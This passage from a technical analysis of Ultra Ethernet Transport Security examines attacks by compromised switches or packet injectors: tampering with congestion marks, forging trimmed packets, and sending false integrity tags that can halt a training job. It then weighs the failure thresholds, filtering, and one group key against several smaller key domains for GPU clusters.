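TSS doesn't authenticate congestion marks, so an attacker who controls a switch can add or remove them. The effect depends on how endpoints adjust their sending rate. Hoefler and colleagues describe an algorithm that every Ultra Ethernet adapter has, which combines the marks with the measured round-trip time:

| Congestion mark | Round-trip time | Sender's reaction |
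|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Leaves its rate unchanged |
| Yes | High | Slows down sharply |
| No | Low | Speeds up quickly |
| No | High | Speeds up gently |

False marks alone can therefore stop a sender from speeding up but don't make it slow down. To slow it down, the attacker would also have to delay packets, which a compromised switch can do. If the attacker instead removes genuine marks, the sender speeds up gently when it should slow down, which prolongs the congestion for everyone on that path.

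A switch could cause at least as much damage by dropping packets, so unauthenticated marks don't give it much additional power. But an attacker who can only inject packets could also exploit trimming. This attacker could copy a genuine packet, cut off the end, mark it as trimmed and send it ahead of the original. The receiver might then ask for a packet that was already on its way. The consortium limits the damage by requiring that a trimmed packet cause no stronger reaction than the loss of the original packet would. An attacker who can only inject packets could still gain some of the power of one who can drop them.

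### Stopping a job with false integrity tags

An attacker can do more harm by exploiting the limit on failed integrity checks. Even without a key, they can send packets with false tags until an endpoint exceeds this limit and drops all the domain's packets. Blocking one endpoint is usually enough to stop a training job.

Suppose an attacker sends 10 million false packets a second, each with 4,096 bytes of data. The threshold that the operator has set then determines how long the domain keeps working:

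| Threshold | Time until the domain stops | Chance that a forgery succeeds first |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about 1,000) | 0.1 milliseconds | At most about 2^-110 |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 0.1 seconds | At most about 2^-100 |
| 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) | 30 hours | At most about 2^-80 |

The chance of a successful forgery is about 2^-70, even with the highest threshold in the table and an attacker who targets 1,000 endpoints at once. The QUIC standard for internet traffic, which also uses AES-GCM, allows 2^52 failed packets per connection. Operators should therefore choose a high threshold and set a separate alarm at a much lower number, so that they learn of an attack long before the domain stops.

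Rotating the key clears the count and restores traffic, but the attacker can start again immediately. Moving the job to a new domain doesn't help for long, since its SDI is readable too. The operator has to find the source or block it. Switches can reject UET packets from ports where no UET endpoint is connected and check that each packet's source address is right for the port it arrives through, as Bedrock does. These filters are less useful when the attacker controls a switch or a cable inside the network.

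Vendors may also interpret the limit differently. The section on encryption algorithms in version 1.0.1 requires the endpoint to drop all packets in the domain. In the threat table, the endpoint closes a connection instead, and the procedure for receiving packets lists only dropping the packet and notifying the domain manager. Closing a connection would also be a problem because a packet with a false tag does not reliably identify the connection under attack. A buyer can check how an endpoint responds by sending it false packets in a test domain with a low threshold.

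### One key for the whole job or several smaller domains

A group key suits a job whose members already have to trust each other, and it avoids the setup that pairwise keys need. The case for it weakens as the job grows, because more endpoints hold the key and compromising any one of them can expose it for the whole job. Suppose each endpoint independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised during a run. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 0.006 percent with six endpoints and about 9.5 percent with 10,000. Smaller domains help less if an attacker exploits a flaw that all the adapters share, because the same attack works on many endpoints.

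An operator could try to get pairwise protection from TSS by creating a domain for each pair of endpoints, but the SDIs would run out quickly. If the adapters support 1,024 domains, the whole network has 1,024 SDIs, which is enough to cover every pair among at most 45 endpoints. Even the full 24-bit range would cover at most 5,793 endpoints.

Domains that follow the job's communication pattern are more practical. In the 64-GPU example, each part of the model is copied on four GPUs, which exchange gradients for it. Those four could share a domain, and its key would give a compromised member access only to gradients for parameters it already has. The job would need 16 such domains, plus another 16 for the groups of four GPUs that pass intermediate results from one stage to the next. If each GPU has its own endpoint and the remaining traffic stays inside the machines, every endpoint would store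 two domain keys.

This arrangement requires adapters that let one JobID use several SDIs, which the consortium leaves optional, and communication software that chooses the right service for each exchange. Larger jobs also need many domains. With 8,192 GPUs in eight stages, each split eight ways and copied 128 times, the same method would need 64 domains for gradients and 1,024 for intermediate results, which together would exceed a limit of 1,024. The operator could combine some groups, and each key would still have far fewer holders than a single key for the whole job.

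For most training runs with one owner and verified adapters, a single domain with regular key rotation is reasonable. Smaller domains are worth the effort when a job includes machines from different organisations, or when no single machine should have access to the whole model.
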